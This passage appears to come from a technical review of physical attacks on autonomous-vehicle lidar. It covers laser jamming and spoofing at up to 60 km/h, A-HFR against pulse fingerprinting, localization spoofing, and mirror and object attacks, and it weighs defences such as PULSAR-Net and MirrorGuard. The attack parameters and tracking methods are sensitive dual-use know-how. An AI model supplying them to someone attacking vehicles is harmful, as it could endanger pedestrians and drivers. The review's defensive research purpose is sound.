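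Sending more pulses in a more complicated pattern would improve fingerprinting but shorten the lidar's range. Eye-safety rules limit the total light, so each of N pulses can have only 1/N of the power, which reduces the range to roughly 1/√N of what a single pulse would reach, or about half with four pulses. Sato and colleagues suggest codes that need fewer pulses, or light at 1,550 nanometres, which is safer for the eye.

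The chip that Nonaka and colleagues designed avoids this cost by checking the brightness of two pulses as well as their spacing. Spacing alone is a weak test because a flood of pulses contains many pairs with roughly the right interval, and a later version of HFR adapts to such fingerprints deliberately. Brightness can serve as a second test because both pulses travel the same path and reflect off the same object. If the lidar sends them in a ratio of 5 to 3 and the object returns a millionth of the light, the echoes still have a ratio of 5 to 3. The lidar accepts a pair only if

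|Δt′ − Δt| ≤ τ and |r′ − r| ≤ ε

where Δt and r are the spacing and brightness ratio that it sent, Δt′ and r′ are those it received, and τ and ε are the permitted errors.

This check preserved 73% of the points, but the test was limited. The researchers scanned an indoor scene, with a pedestrian 40 m away, at two laser strengths in separate scans, rather than sending pairs of pulses that differed in brightness. The chip has not yet applied the check live.

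The damage is harder to repair in software. Sato and colleagues suggested looking for the random scatter that HFR produces, which rarely occurs naturally. This could trigger an alarm but would not recover the hidden object. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) argues that the attacked point cloud is close to pure noise and no longer contains enough information to rebuild the scene. It proposes using the full record of light that reached the receiver, which may still contain the genuine echo alongside the false ones.

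### Continuous-wave lidar

Frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) lidar avoids pulses altogether. It sends a steady beam whose frequency rises at a constant rate, called the chirp rate, and mixes the returning light with the light it is sending at that moment. Since the echo left earlier, its frequency is lower, and the difference reveals the delay:

f = γτ

Here γ is the chirp rate and τ is the round-trip time. If the frequency rises by 10 gigahertz in 100 microseconds, light from an object 30 m away returns after 200 nanoseconds, which produces a frequency difference of 20 megahertz.

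The mixing in FMCW lidar rejects light that does not closely match the lidar's own laser, including sunlight and ordinary laser pulses, so HFR should have little effect. Even two lasers from the same production batch can differ in frequency by far more than the lidar's 10-gigahertz sweep. According to *Secure FMCW LiDAR Systems with Frequency Encryption* (Rezaei, Hussein and Moazeni, 2022), the only way to jam such a receiver is with enough power to damage it.

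They argue that a determined attacker could still spoof it. The attacker would tune a laser to match the victim's over several scans, measure the chirp rate and send back a delayed copy. An extra delay of 67 nanoseconds would make an object at 30 m appear at 40 m. The copy could be up to ten million times stronger than the genuine echo, because an object scatters light in all directions while the attacker can aim a narrow beam. The main obstacle is time, since in their example the lidar faces the attacker for only 100 microseconds in every 50 milliseconds.

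A proposed defence is to change the chirp rate at random. If the frequency of the attacker's copy rises at the wrong rate, the difference between it and the frequency of the lidar's light keeps changing during the measurement, so the copy doesn't produce one clear frequency.

The researchers only simulated the attack and the defence, because they had no commercial FMCW lidar of this type to test. Rezaei and Hussein (2023) were still waiting for the chip for their attack hardware. Sato and colleagues did not test an FMCW lidar either, and Nonaka and colleagues consider the technology somewhat robust by nature but too expensive for much of the car market. A manufacturer can reasonably claim that an FMCW lidar filters out sunlight and light from other cars' lidars, but that claim does not cover an attacker who has matched the laser. Only a test on a real sensor could show how difficult that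 matching is.

### Several lidars on one car

A carmaker can also fit more than one lidar. Lee and colleagues simulated a car with one, two or three VLP-16 sensors in a model of a Tokyo district. The two sensors were stacked about 7 cm apart, and the three were in a row across the roof, 55 cm apart. Autoware merges the sensors' point clouds before it looks for objects, so a second lidar can fill the gap that an attack leaves in the first one's point cloud.

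The researchers applied the Object Removal Attack, strengthened to 400 points, and the Physical Removal Attack across 40 degrees. They defined the success rate as the share of previously detected objects that the detector missed under attack. The table shows how much lower this rate was than with one lidar.

| Attack | Target | Two lidars | Three lidars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object Removal Attack | vehicles | 75% | 83% |
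| Object Removal Attack | pedestrians | 100% | 100% |
| Physical Removal Attack | vehicles | 65% | 83% |
| Physical Removal Attack | pedestrians | 55% | 75% |

Under the 400-point attack, the detector found only about 30% of vehicles with one lidar, but more than 99% with two or three. The pedestrian figures are of little use, because with one lidar the detector found fewer than 5% of pedestrians even without an attack. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the detector's training data and the simulated pedestrians.

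The vehicle results are convincing for the case tested, in which the attacker disrupts only the central lidar. Lee and colleagues expect that an attacker would have to disrupt every lidar that can detect the target. A synchronized attack would require tracking each sensor's firing schedule separately. HFR, which they did not test, works without knowledge of these schedules, so one widened beam might disrupt two sensors 7 cm apart. Spreading the lidars around the car would make this harder, but fewer would then cover the same object.

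Merging the point clouds also does not protect against phantoms, because the combined scan includes false points from one lidar along with the genuine points from the others. To reject a phantom, the software would have to compare the point clouds before merging them and decide which one to use.

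## Roadside attacks on moving vehicles

Most of the laser attacks described so far targeted a stationary lidar. Cao and colleagues attacked the fastest target, a vehicle moving at about 5 km/h, and hid a traffic cone from its lidar. A car at 60 km/h is much harder to attack, because the attacker has to start from further away, keep the beam on a small moving sensor and finish within seconds.

At 60 km/h, a car needs about 20 m to stop once the brakes engage, so an attack that hides a pedestrian has to start before the car is that close to the pedestrian and last until it is too late to brake. From 100 m away, an aiming error of one degree makes the beam miss the lidar by 1.7 m.

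As the car gets closer, precision matters less and turning speed matters more. If the car travels at speed v and its lidar will pass the attacker at a sideways distance s, the attacker must turn at a rate of

ω = v·s/r²

where r is the current distance between them. For a car at 60 km/h that will pass 3 m to the side, this is 0.3 degrees per second at 100 m but 29 degrees per second at 10 m.

The car takes 4.8 seconds to cover the 80 m between that 100 m distance and its braking distance. A lidar that scans ten times a second completes 48 scans in that time. A removal attack has to succeed in many consecutive scans, or the tracker may pick up the object. An injection attack is less demanding because a phantom that lasts for a few scans may trigger hard braking.

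### Finding, following and hitting the lidar

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a roadside system for attacking moving vehicles. It locates and tracks a vehicle's lidar and aims the attack light at it.

Cao and colleagues located the lidar with an ordinary camera and a network trained to recognize its housing. When Sato and colleagues tested that approach, it found the lidar every time at 5 m but never at 10 m, where the housing was too small in the image. They instead used an infrared camera, which records the light that the lidar sends out. This light cannot be hidden, and the method works at night and with different lidar models. In an indoor test with three lidars at distances of up to 20 m, it succeeded at least 90% of the time.

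A spinning lidar sweeps its light across the camera only about ten times a second, and at 60 km/h the car moves 1.7 m between sweeps. Tracking software has to estimate the lidar's position in between and ignore false sightings. In a test with a lidar pushed towards the camera on a cart at about 8 km/h, choosing the brightest pixel sometimes selected sunlight reflected from a street lamp. A network that processed several frames together tracked the lidar correctly in 95% of frames, but in only 55% at distances of 2 to 4 m.

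The system turns only left and right, so it needs a flat, straight road, and the attacker has to know the lidar's height in advance. Its two wide beams cover more than 100 times the area of earlier attack beams, which makes up for small aiming errors. In a test at 60 km/h, with the car 20 to 30 m from a pedestrian, a single narrower beam removed 61% of the pedestrian's points and the two wide beams removed 97%.

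### Getting past pulse fingerprints

High-frequency removal (HFR) had worked poorly on lidars with pulse fingerprinting, because a false pair of pulses has the right spacing only by chance. Sato and colleagues estimate that chance as

p = min(1, Tα/Tₐ)

where Tα is the timing error that the lidar tolerates and Tₐ is the time between attack pulses. If the lidar tolerated 50 nanoseconds and the attack pulses came every 500, one attempt in ten would succeed. If they came every 50, all of them would.

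An attacker cannot just fire faster, because the laser overheats and its pulses become weaker than the real echoes. In laboratory tests on two fingerprinting lidars, the Hesai XT32 and AT128, ordinary HFR removed at most about 20% of the points at any firing rate.

Adaptive HFR, or A-HFR, gives the laser time to cool by firing rapidly only while the lidar is scanning the object that the attacker wants to hide. If that object lies within an area 20 degrees wide and 20 degrees high, the laser can stay off for 97% of each scan. The attacker has to know roughly where the lidar is pointing, and can work this out by detecting the lidar's light as it sweeps past. The exact timing of each pulse doesn't matter, so timing randomization should offer little protection.

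This allowed A-HFR to fire pulses more than 25 times as often as ordinary HFR. In the laboratory, A-HFR removed all the points in a 20-degree sector of the AT128's scan and 96% in the XT32's. Widening the sector leaves less time for cooling. At 60 degrees, A-HFR still removed 90% of points on the AT128 but only 38% on the XT32. Outdoors, with everything stationary, it hid a car 12 m from an XT32 in 98% of scans over 15 seconds.

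The protection fingerprinting gives therefore depends on its tolerance. A smaller tolerance forces the attacker to fire faster, which overheats the equipment sooner, while a large one gives almost no protection. Ordinary HFR was enough to remove all the points in a 20-degree sector on a third fingerprinting lidar, the Livox Mid-360.

### Sensor tests at up to 60 km/h

For the high-speed tests, Sato and colleagues rented a private road. They placed their system 2 m from the driving lane and a pedestrian 10 m in front of it, also beside the lane. A car with a lidar on its roof approached them four times at each of six speeds, from 10 to 60 km/h. The car was at most 110 m from the system. A person drove the car, so these tests show only whether a detector could find the pedestrian in the lidar data.

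The HFR tests used a Livox Horizon, which has timing randomization, and the manufacturer's detector. The A-HFR tests used the AT128 and Apollo's PointPillars. The table gives the share of scans in which each detector missed the pedestrian. In the attack columns, the car was moving at 60 km/h.

| Distance from car to pedestrian | Horizon, HFR | Horizon, no attack | AT128, A-HFR | AT128, no attack |
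|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

The HFR result is strong. Without an attack, the detector found the pedestrian in every scan between 10 and 40 m, but under attack it almost never did until the car was within braking distance. The attack was no less successful at higher speeds. But the samples are small. At ten scans per second, a car at 60 km/h produces about six scans in 10 m, or 24 over four runs, so 96% could mean a single miss.

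The A-HFR result is much weaker than the headline figure of 100% suggests. At 20 to 30 m, the detector missed the pedestrian about as often without the attack as with it. Closer than 10 m, it missed the pedestrian more often without the attack, so something else must have affected the comparison. A-HFR clearly hid the pedestrian beyond 40 m, but these tests do not show that it would keep a pedestrian hidden until it was too late for a car to stop.

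Sato and colleagues blame the attack system's receiver. It sometimes failed to detect the lidar's light, and the laser then did not fire during that scan. They expect a better receiver, or timing carried over from the previous scan, to help, but tested neither.

They also injected a phantom wall in front of the car at 60 km/h, using synchronized pulses against a Velodyne VLP-32c, an older lidar with a predictable firing pattern. Its false points come in pairs at the same distance, which hardly matters for a wall. The number of points peaked at an average of 1,016 when the wall was 20 to 30 m away. They spanned about 10 degrees, or 4.5 m at 25 m, enough to block a lane. At 50 to 60 m there were only 248 points. The researchers argue that a car would have to brake hard for such a wall, but at this speed they measured only the injected points, not the car's response.

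### Tests on a self-driving vehicle at 5 and 15 km/h

Sato and colleagues then attacked a vehicle that the open-source software Autoware was driving. They describe this as the first lidar spoofing attack on a vehicle controlled by such software. The vehicle was a small development platform with a VLP-32c lidar, and its detector simply grouped nearby points into objects.

In the removal test, the vehicle drove towards an inflatable mock car the size of an SUV. Without an attack it stopped 7 m away. Under HFR it failed to detect the mock car and drove into it at about 5 km/h, the highest speed the researchers considered safe for their equipment. In the injection test, the vehicle was travelling at 15 km/h when a phantom wall appeared ahead. It stopped and did not move again while the attack continued.

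The low speed makes aiming easier, but in one respect it makes the removal test harder for the attacker. A vehicle braking at 6 m/s² from 5 km/h stops in about 16 cm, so the mock car had to remain undetected almost until contact. At 60 km/h, a car that reappears 15 m ahead is too close to avoid. Together with the sensor tests, this makes a high-speed collision plausible for a vehicle that relies on the same kind of lidar and software.

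But nobody has shown one. The researchers give no success rate for the whole-vehicle tests, and they did not try A-HFR in them. The vehicle also had no camera or radar detection to contradict the lidar. According to the review *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), for a removal attack to cause a collision, the attack has to be nearly continuous, the hidden object has to be close, and the lidar has to dominate sensor fusion. The Autoware test was designed to meet all of these conditions.

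### Corrupting the vehicle's position

A roadside attacker can also interfere with localization, which often relies on scan matching. Scan matching searches for the shift and rotation that best align the latest scan with an earlier scan or a stored map. It does this by minimizing the sum of squares Σeᵢ², where eᵢ is the remaining distance between point i and its nearest match.

A flat wall helps fix a car's position only in the direction perpendicular to the wall. If the car drives along a smooth wall, moving the scan forwards or backwards barely changes the gaps, much as a camera image doesn't show how far a stripe has moved along its own length. Something else, such as a sign or the end of a building, has to fix the car's position along the road.

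Suppose 100 points lie on a wall beside the road and five on a sign facing the car. The sideways position rests on 100 points and the forward position on five. If an attack removes the sign, the forward position is undetermined. If the attacker instead adds 20 points that match a forward shift of 1 m, the software minimizes

5x² + 20(x − 1)²

and places the car x = 20/25 = 0.8 m too far forward. The 100 points on the wall do nothing to prevent this.

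In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) use this to measure how vulnerable a place is. They compute the matrix H = ΣJᵢᵀJᵢ, in which Jᵢ describes how the gap at point i changes when the car's estimated position or orientation changes. The scan constrains the estimate least in the direction of the eigenvector of H with the smallest eigenvalue. They then score each point by how closely the direction it constrains matches this one. In the example, the points on the sign would score 1 and those on the wall 0.

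A single attack device can alter a sector of about 80 degrees, so an attack is more likely to succeed when the high-scoring points are close together. On a street with buildings on all sides, the points outside the sector are usually enough for correct matching. In an open area, one building or group of trees may supply nearly all the useful points, and an attacker can disrupt them all at once.

The table gives the average position error, in metres, for three localization programs. KISS-ICP and A-LOAM match each scan against recent ones, while hdl_localization uses a stored map. The simulated columns compare the places with the lowest and highest vulnerability scores, and the last two columns come from an outdoor test with a real laser.

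| Program | Simulated injection, least vulnerable places | Simulated injection, most vulnerable places | Outdoor injection | Outdoor removal (HFR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 0.6 | 16.7 | 4.8 | 8.4 |
| A-LOAM | 0.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| hdl_localization | 0.3 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 4.2 |

Even the smallest outdoor error is large for a car. *SLAMSpoof* cites an earlier analysis in which a deviation of 0.29 m on a local road or 0.74 m on a highway is enough to touch the lane marking. The paper's summary reports errors of at least 4.2 m in all three programs, but this applies only to removal. Injection was less effective outdoors than in simulation, probably because the attack system could place false points in only 8 to 10 of the lidar's 32 layers.

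Results in vulnerable places also varied widely. For hdl_localization, the simulated average of 3.0 m had a spread of 5.1 m. A high location score did not guarantee a large error either. In a separate simulation of HFR, devices placed at the ten highest-scoring points on the route caused an average error of 0.4 m, less than the 1.1 m from random placement. When placement also took into account where the important objects stood, the error rose to 14.1 m.

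The outdoor test favoured the attacker in two ways. The researchers limited the lidar's range to 50 m so that vulnerability would vary along the course, which also removed distant landmarks. The programs also used lidar alone, with no satellite positioning or inertial sensor (which measures acceleration and rotation). The researchers report errors in the computed path. They do not give the vehicle's speed or report that it steered by that path.

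### Moving walls in places with many landmarks

*D-SLAMSpoof*, which Nagata and colleagues published in March 2026, extends the attack to streets and interiors full of landmarks. The earlier injection attack created a curved wall at a fixed distance from the lidar. Different parts of a curved wall constrain the position estimate in different directions, so their effects partly cancel. The new attack uses a flat wall or a corner, whose points all pull the estimate in one or two directions.

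It also moves the wall steadily towards or away from the lidar, so that in every scan the car itself appears to have moved, and the errors add up. A static phantom looks nearly the same in successive scans, so after a while it only makes it seem that little has changed.

The wall cannot move too fast, because matching software ignores pairs of points that are further apart than some limit. If the limit is 1 m and the lidar scans ten times a second, the fastest useful speed is 10 m/s. In simulation, the error was largest at 9.8 m/s, and halving the limit lowered that speed to 4.9 m/s, as expected.

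The simulated attacks came from 100 positions along each of three routes through a university campus, and counted as successful if they caused a position error of at least 3 m. The static wall succeeded 22.8% of the time and D-SLAMSpoof 87.2%. Two of the three programs, FAST-LIO2 and GLIM, combine the lidar with an inertial sensor. *SLAMSpoof* suggested this combination as a defence, but it is evidently not enough if the software lets strong lidar evidence outweigh the inertial measurements.

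In an indoor test with a real laser and a VLP-16 on a robot-like platform, D-SLAMSpoof succeeded almost 100% of the time on all three programs. This figure comes from 100 runs of the software on the recorded data, each with a different random starting value, not from 100 separate laser attacks. Nagata and colleagues do not give the platform's speed. They acknowledge that the attack depends on the lidar firing in a predictable pattern, so timing randomization or fingerprinting might stop it.

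Their own defence, ISD-SLAM, compares the direction and speed of travel computed from the lidar with those from the inertial sensor and combines the differences in one score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software discards the lidar position and continues with inertial navigation alone. After the attack it restarts scan matching and joins the new path to the old one.

In simulation, 96% of the alarms were correct and the defence caught 97% of the errors that spoofing caused. It needs only sensors that most autonomous vehicles already have, but the researchers tuned the score's settings on known routes and found it hard to choose them for unknown ones. They did not test an attacker who tries to stay below the threshold. Shifting the position by 0.15 m/s, for example, would produce an error of 0.75 m in five seconds. Inertial navigation also drifts, so it can replace the lidar only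 during a short attack.

### Detecting a jammed lidar and rebuilding its scan

Two other defences examine the light a lidar receives before the lidar reduces it to points. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) proposed one that detects spoofing. According to Nagata and colleagues, it analyses the raw waveform, the record of how the received light rises and falls after each pulse. Most commercial lidars do not give users access to this record. A later study by some of the same researchers gives the detection rate as 90% or more, even with the car at cruising speed. Neither account mentions a test against an attacker who adapts to the detector.

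In *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks*, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) try to recover the scene as well, using a network called PULSAR-Net. Under HFR, the waveform still contains the genuine echo alongside the attack pulses.

To separate attack pulses from genuine echoes, PULSAR-Net uses the fact that many modern lidars measure several directions at once. The attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so every receiver records the same pattern of attack pulses. The genuine echoes differ from receiver to receiver because each comes from a different spot. If one receiver faces a car 15 m away and the next faces a wall 45 m away, their echoes arrive 200 nanoseconds apart, while the attack pulses arrive together.

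PULSAR-Net labels each part of the waveform as background, genuine echo or attack pulse, then deletes the attack pulses and takes the strongest remaining peak. Subtracting the average of all the receivers instead leaves traces of the attack that the lidar registers as objects. On simulated nuScenes scans with five simultaneous measurements, PULSAR-Net placed 86% of points within half a metre of their true distance, compared with 38% for the subtraction method. With only one measurement at a time, PULSAR-Net still placed 68% of points correctly, but a PointPillars detector could find almost nothing in the result.

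Yoshida and colleagues also tested PULSAR-Net on a nearly production-ready lidar, which they developed with a major supplier to output the waveform. They attacked it with ordinary HFR in four stationary scenes and three driving scenes, at up to 30.5 km/h. The table gives the mean average precision of three detectors, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Scene | Lidar data | PointPillars | CenterPoint | PV-RCNN |
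|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | no attack | 49.7 | 67.1 | 44.0 |
| Stationary | attacked | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Stationary | attacked, then rebuilt | 49.8 | 69.4 | 49.8 |
| Driving | attacked | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Driving | attacked, then rebuilt | 50.7 | 63.1 | 53.8 |

With the best detector, the network recovered 92% of the vehicles the attack had erased in the stationary scenes and 73% in the driving scenes. Since the researchers could not repeat the drives without an attack, nobody knows how many of the other 27% the detector would have missed anyway. They also did not count how often the network created phantom objects while driving. They recommend switching the network on only after a separate detector raises an alarm, and slowing down or moving to a safe place even then. The network processes about 32 scans per second on a powerful graphics card, which is fast enough for a car.

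These are the best results so far against HFR, but the attacks were less demanding than the researchers suggest. They trained the network on simulated pulses with random timing and brightness, which they describe as strictly harder than HFR or A-HFR. However, A-HFR fired faster against both the AT128 and the XT32 than the simulated attack did, and the researchers did not test A-HFR physically.

They also did not test an attacker who knows about the defence. PULSAR-Net would be much less effective if an attacker could send a different pattern to each receiver. Yoshida and colleagues argue that this would require aiming several beams, each no more than a millimetre wide, at a moving lidar from up to 100 m away. Their argument is convincing at long range, given how much difficulty Sato and colleagues had with a single target, but less so in slow traffic. An attacker might also saturate the receiver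 with steady light, in which case the genuine echo might never appear in the waveform and could not be recovered.

### Public roads and manufacturers

Sato and colleagues see no major technical obstacle to using their system on a public road. The device cost about $2,300, and the laboratory equipment that ran it cost about $10,000 more. The team suggests that an attacker might want to damage the reputation of a driverless service. However, neither their paper nor the later ones by Nagata's and Yoshida's teams cite a recorded malicious attack on a lidar on a public road.

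That is weak evidence that none has happened, since a brief attack could be mistaken for an ordinary sensor fault. A company that stores its lidar data could later check it for the random scatter that HFR leaves. Sato and colleagues recommend that a vehicle at least slow down when it detects such scatter. They doubt that extra lidars would help much, because designers tend to avoid pointing two at the same area, where they can interfere with each other, and because an attacker could use several devices.

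Before publishing, Sato and colleagues informed five lidar suppliers and eight companies that develop driving systems. One carmaker asked them to delay publication further while it investigated the impact. The researchers do not name the carmaker or report what it found, and they do not mention any manufacturer changing a product as a result. They also acknowledge that robotaxi operators such as Waymo may have their own defences, which outsiders have not tested.

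Nearly all the evidence on moving vehicles comes from one group of collaborators. Keio University's *Discovery of a Method to Disable Autonomous Driving Sensors* (2025) announced the high-speed attack as joint work between Kentaro Yoshioka's team and researchers at the University of California, Irvine. Yoshioka also worked on both localization studies and both waveform defences, so the same laboratory has developed the leading attacks and the defences against them. The laboratory can therefore test its defences against realistic attacks, but a rival team would have more reason to look for ways around them.

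## Attacks that need no laser: objects, mirrors and electromagnetic interference

A laser attacker has to aim at a moving lidar and, to place a phantom precisely, match the lidar's timing. Researchers have also attacked lidar without a laser, using solid objects and mirrors to change what its own pulses hit, and radio-frequency signals to disturb the electronics that process the echoes. Only some of the defences described so far work against these attacks, because most check for forged pulses or for points that no solid object would produce.

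### Objects that hide a car

An object on or near a car adds real points to the point cloud. A detector classifies a car from its points and those around them, so extra points in the right place can lower the detector's confidence until it no longer draws a box around the car. In *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) review how these attacks developed. The earliest used computed shapes that worked only in particular scenes. In 2020, Tu and colleagues computed a rooftop object that could hide different cars in different scenes. Computed shapes can lose their effect in practice because lidar samples uneven surfaces imperfectly.

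In 2021, Zhu and colleagues searched for sensitive positions instead of shapes. They found places around a car where ordinary reflective objects, such as pieces of cardboard or hovering drones, could hide it. *OBJVanish* (2025) proposes using a text description to generate whole objects that detectors miss. According to its abstract, attacks that optimize small changes to lidar points rarely make an object disappear completely.

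Timing randomization and pulse fingerprinting cannot stop these attacks, because every echo comes from the lidar's own pulse. CARLO and Shadow-Catcher examine boxes that the detector has drawn, so they miss a hidden car, which has no box. Looking for shadows without a detected object should work in principle, since the car still blocks beams, but Zhang and colleagues report that this takes tens of seconds per scene. Another defence searches for suspicious points and removes them, but it can take several seconds per scan, which is also too slow for a moving car.

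Training on known attacks has reduced attack success rates only slightly, because attackers can vary the objects. A camera can still detect a car with cardboard beside it, although an attacker may target the camera too. Zhang and colleagues propose a faster defence that uses a generative network to remove the added points before the detector runs. They report high detection rates with little delay in simulated and real tests.

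### A shadow that looks like a car

Objects can also make a detector report a car on an empty road. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) laid a flat mirror sheet in a traffic lane. The lidar's light hits the sheet at a shallow angle and bounces onwards instead of returning to the sensor. The lidar therefore records no road surface there, and the gap resembles the shadow behind a vehicle.

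Some detectors mistake this gap for a car because of how they were trained. KITTI's annotators marked cars even when the lidar had recorded few or no points on them, probably because they could see the camera images too. Of the 28,242 marked cars, 332 have no lidar points, and about 10% have ten or fewer. A detector can learn from these examples that an empty area of the right shape is a car.

The researchers used simulation to find a sheet size that worked over a range of distances, then tested a sheet of that size outdoors with a stationary Ouster lidar. They recorded 50 scans at each distance. The table gives the share of scans in which each detector reported a nonexistent object on the sheet.

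| Detector | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m | 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 0% | 100% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| SECOND-IoU | 0% | 98% | 0% | 12% | 0% |

In simulation, the sheet fooled PointPillars continuously from 11 to 21 m. A car at 60 km/h covers those 10 m in 0.6 seconds. A lidar running at ten scans per second makes six scans in that time, which might be enough to trigger braking. The outdoor test did not include a moving car.

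The attack also depends heavily on the training data. It failed against versions of PointPillars trained on nuScenes and Lyft, whose annotators mark only objects that contain lidar points. When Kobayashi and colleagues relabelled KITTI similarly, the attack became much less effective. Relabelling would therefore remove most of the problem, but the researchers note that marking fully hidden objects helps a vehicle keep track of them. The attack never worked on PointRCNN, which processes individual points.

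Their defence, BBValidator, counts the points in each detected box and rejects the box if there are too few. It can ignore the lowest few centimetres, so that points from the road don't count. With suitable settings it rejected the phantom in all 111 attacked scans, while accuracy on KITTI stayed at 77.3%. Higher thresholds sometimes made it reject real vehicles. An attacker might defeat it by placing small objects on the sheet to supply the missing points, but the researchers did not test this.

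CARLO should also reject this phantom, because beams aimed just above the sheet pass through the space where the car appears to be and return from the road behind it. In the study, adding a camera did not remove the phantom, because the fusion system accepted any object that either sensor detected.

### How braking software reacts

The danger of a false or missing object depends on the software that controls the brakes. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) simulated two simple controllers, one for emergency braking and one for adaptive cruise control. They inserted errors after the detector, so their results show the consequences of an error, but not how easily a physical object could cause one.

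No collisions occurred in runs without errors. When the vehicle ahead on a highway disappeared from the detections for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The controller treated the vehicle as a new object when it reappeared, and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. A phantom on the highway triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of runs, and in nearly three quarters of those cases it lasted less than 0.3 seconds. If detections alternated between frames, the car repeatedly braked and accelerated in about half the runs.

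Simple safeguards reduced these failures. Requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames cut false emergency braking by 63.7%. Slowing down whenever detections became unstable reduced the highway collision rate from 27.3% to 9.4%, but increased travel time by 6.8%. Limiting sudden changes in braking made the car's motion smoother. With all the safeguards active, collisions across all scenarios fell by 68.9%.

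These safeguards don't depend on how the attacker caused the error, so they could also help against lasers. But a phantom that lasts half a second would pass a three-frame test at ten frames per second. The study also used a simple tracker. Trackers like the ones Xiao and colleagues described, which keep following a car through many missed detections, should cope better with short gaps.

### How a mirror misplaces an object

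Suppose a mirror stands 5 m from a lidar and reflects its beam onto an object 4 m from the mirror. The echo returns by the same route, so the light travels 2 × (5 + 4) = 18 m and the lidar computes a distance of 9 m. The lidar plots the point in the direction it fired, which puts it 4 m behind the mirror. Many such points form a mirror image of the object. If the mirror instead directs the beam at the sky, no echo returns, and whatever stands behind the mirror is missing from the scan.

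In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) tested both effects with mirrors that cost about $60. To hide an object, they placed a mirror between a stationary car and a traffic cone 4 m away. The cone disappeared from the point cloud at all four mirror angles they tried. In another test, Autoware marked the space as free, even though the cone and the mirror stood there.

Mirror tiles at the corner of an intersection created a phantom by reflecting an approaching car's own body back to its lidar. With two tiles, Autoware reported an unknown object. With four, it reported a vehicle with about 65% confidence, and with six, its confidence rose to 74%.

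They then let Autoware drive the car at 8 km/h towards the six tiles, and it stopped for the phantom at each of three mirror angles. At one angle, the phantom appeared only a few metres away and the car braked abruptly. At another, the car stopped well before the turn. The researchers give no success rate for these drives, and they tested only in clear, dry weather.

As with solid objects, pulse fingerprinting and timing randomization do not help against mirrors. *MirrorGuard*, a defence study by Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026), tested three of the laser-phantom checks on real mirror recordings. CARLO and ADoPT missed all 191 phantoms, and Shadow-Catcher could not distinguish them from real vehicles. This is probably because a reflected car also blocks the reflected view behind it, which gives the phantom a realistic shadow. The phantom can also persist over many scans, as a real car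 would.

Yahia and colleagues tried a thermal camera as a defence. It showed the mirror that hid the cone as a cool rectangle on the warmer road, and showed no heat source where the lidar had detected a phantom car. Hot weather, dirt on the lens or a small, distant mirror could make the defence less reliable.

The researchers also suggest comparing the lidar with an ordinary camera, but cameras miss real objects in the dark. A camera close to the lidar may also record the same reflection in nearly the same direction, which could make the phantom seem real. They did not test this.

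### Removing mirror images with MirrorGuard

MirrorGuard filters the point cloud before it reaches the detector. Three of its five developers had also worked on the mirror attack. It relies on three properties of a reflection:

- The line from the lidar to each phantom point passes through the mirror's outline.
- The mirror is opaque, so the lidar cannot receive a direct echo from behind it.
- The phantom is dim, because light hits the mirror on the way out and again on the way back. A mirror that reflects 80% of the light leaves 0.8² = 64% after both reflections.

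The recorded phantoms were much dimmer than this example, at 14% to 17% of the brightness of their surroundings at the same range. Their brightness also depends on the reflected object, and a dark car returns little light even without a mirror.

MirrorGuard finds large, flat, upright surfaces, then looks for objects that appear behind them. It usually needs four scans to confirm a phantom. Until then, it holds back the points in suspicious directions (about 5% of a scan in the real recordings) and passes on the rest.

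Bouferroum and colleagues tested MirrorGuard on nine recordings of the original attack. It removed 96.31% of the phantom vehicle's points, and 98.30% of all the points it removed were reflections. It also removed 483 of the 22.9 million other points, but that rate understates its errors near mirrors because most of the 22.9 million points were nowhere near one. In the region behind surfaces that MirrorGuard had identified as possible mirrors, it removed 48 of 33,906 genuine points, or 0.14%.

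The table shows how this affected detection and driving. The first two rows come from real recordings, and the last two from simulated drives with Autoware.

| Result | Without MirrorGuard | With MirrorGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with a phantom in the car's path, out of 85 | 41 | 1 |
| Real objects detected | 3,296 | 3,275 |
| Attack drives in which the car stopped, out of 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Attack drives in which a following car hit it, out of 5 | 5 | 0 |

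The filter takes 59 milliseconds per scan on an ordinary processor, but holding back suspicious points causes a longer delay. In the simulated drives, these points reached Autoware 0.73 seconds after the scan, and a car at 30 km/h travels 6.1 m in that time. Points from a real pedestrian in a suspicious direction would therefore also reach the detector late. Speed also limits the defence. At 35 km/h, it missed the phantom in two of ten simulated drives because the phantom appeared in only three scans.

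The researchers also considered an attacker who knows how MirrorGuard works. When they roughly doubled the phantom's brightness, the share of its points that MirrorGuard removed fell to 89.3% in the real recordings and 81.6% in simulation. Switching off the brightness test stopped brighter phantoms from weakening the defence, but MirrorGuard then removed only 89.2% of the phantom's points in the real recordings and 79.6% in simulation. An attacker could also place the phantom beside a real person, which in simulation made MirrorGuard remove up to 7.2% of the person's points.

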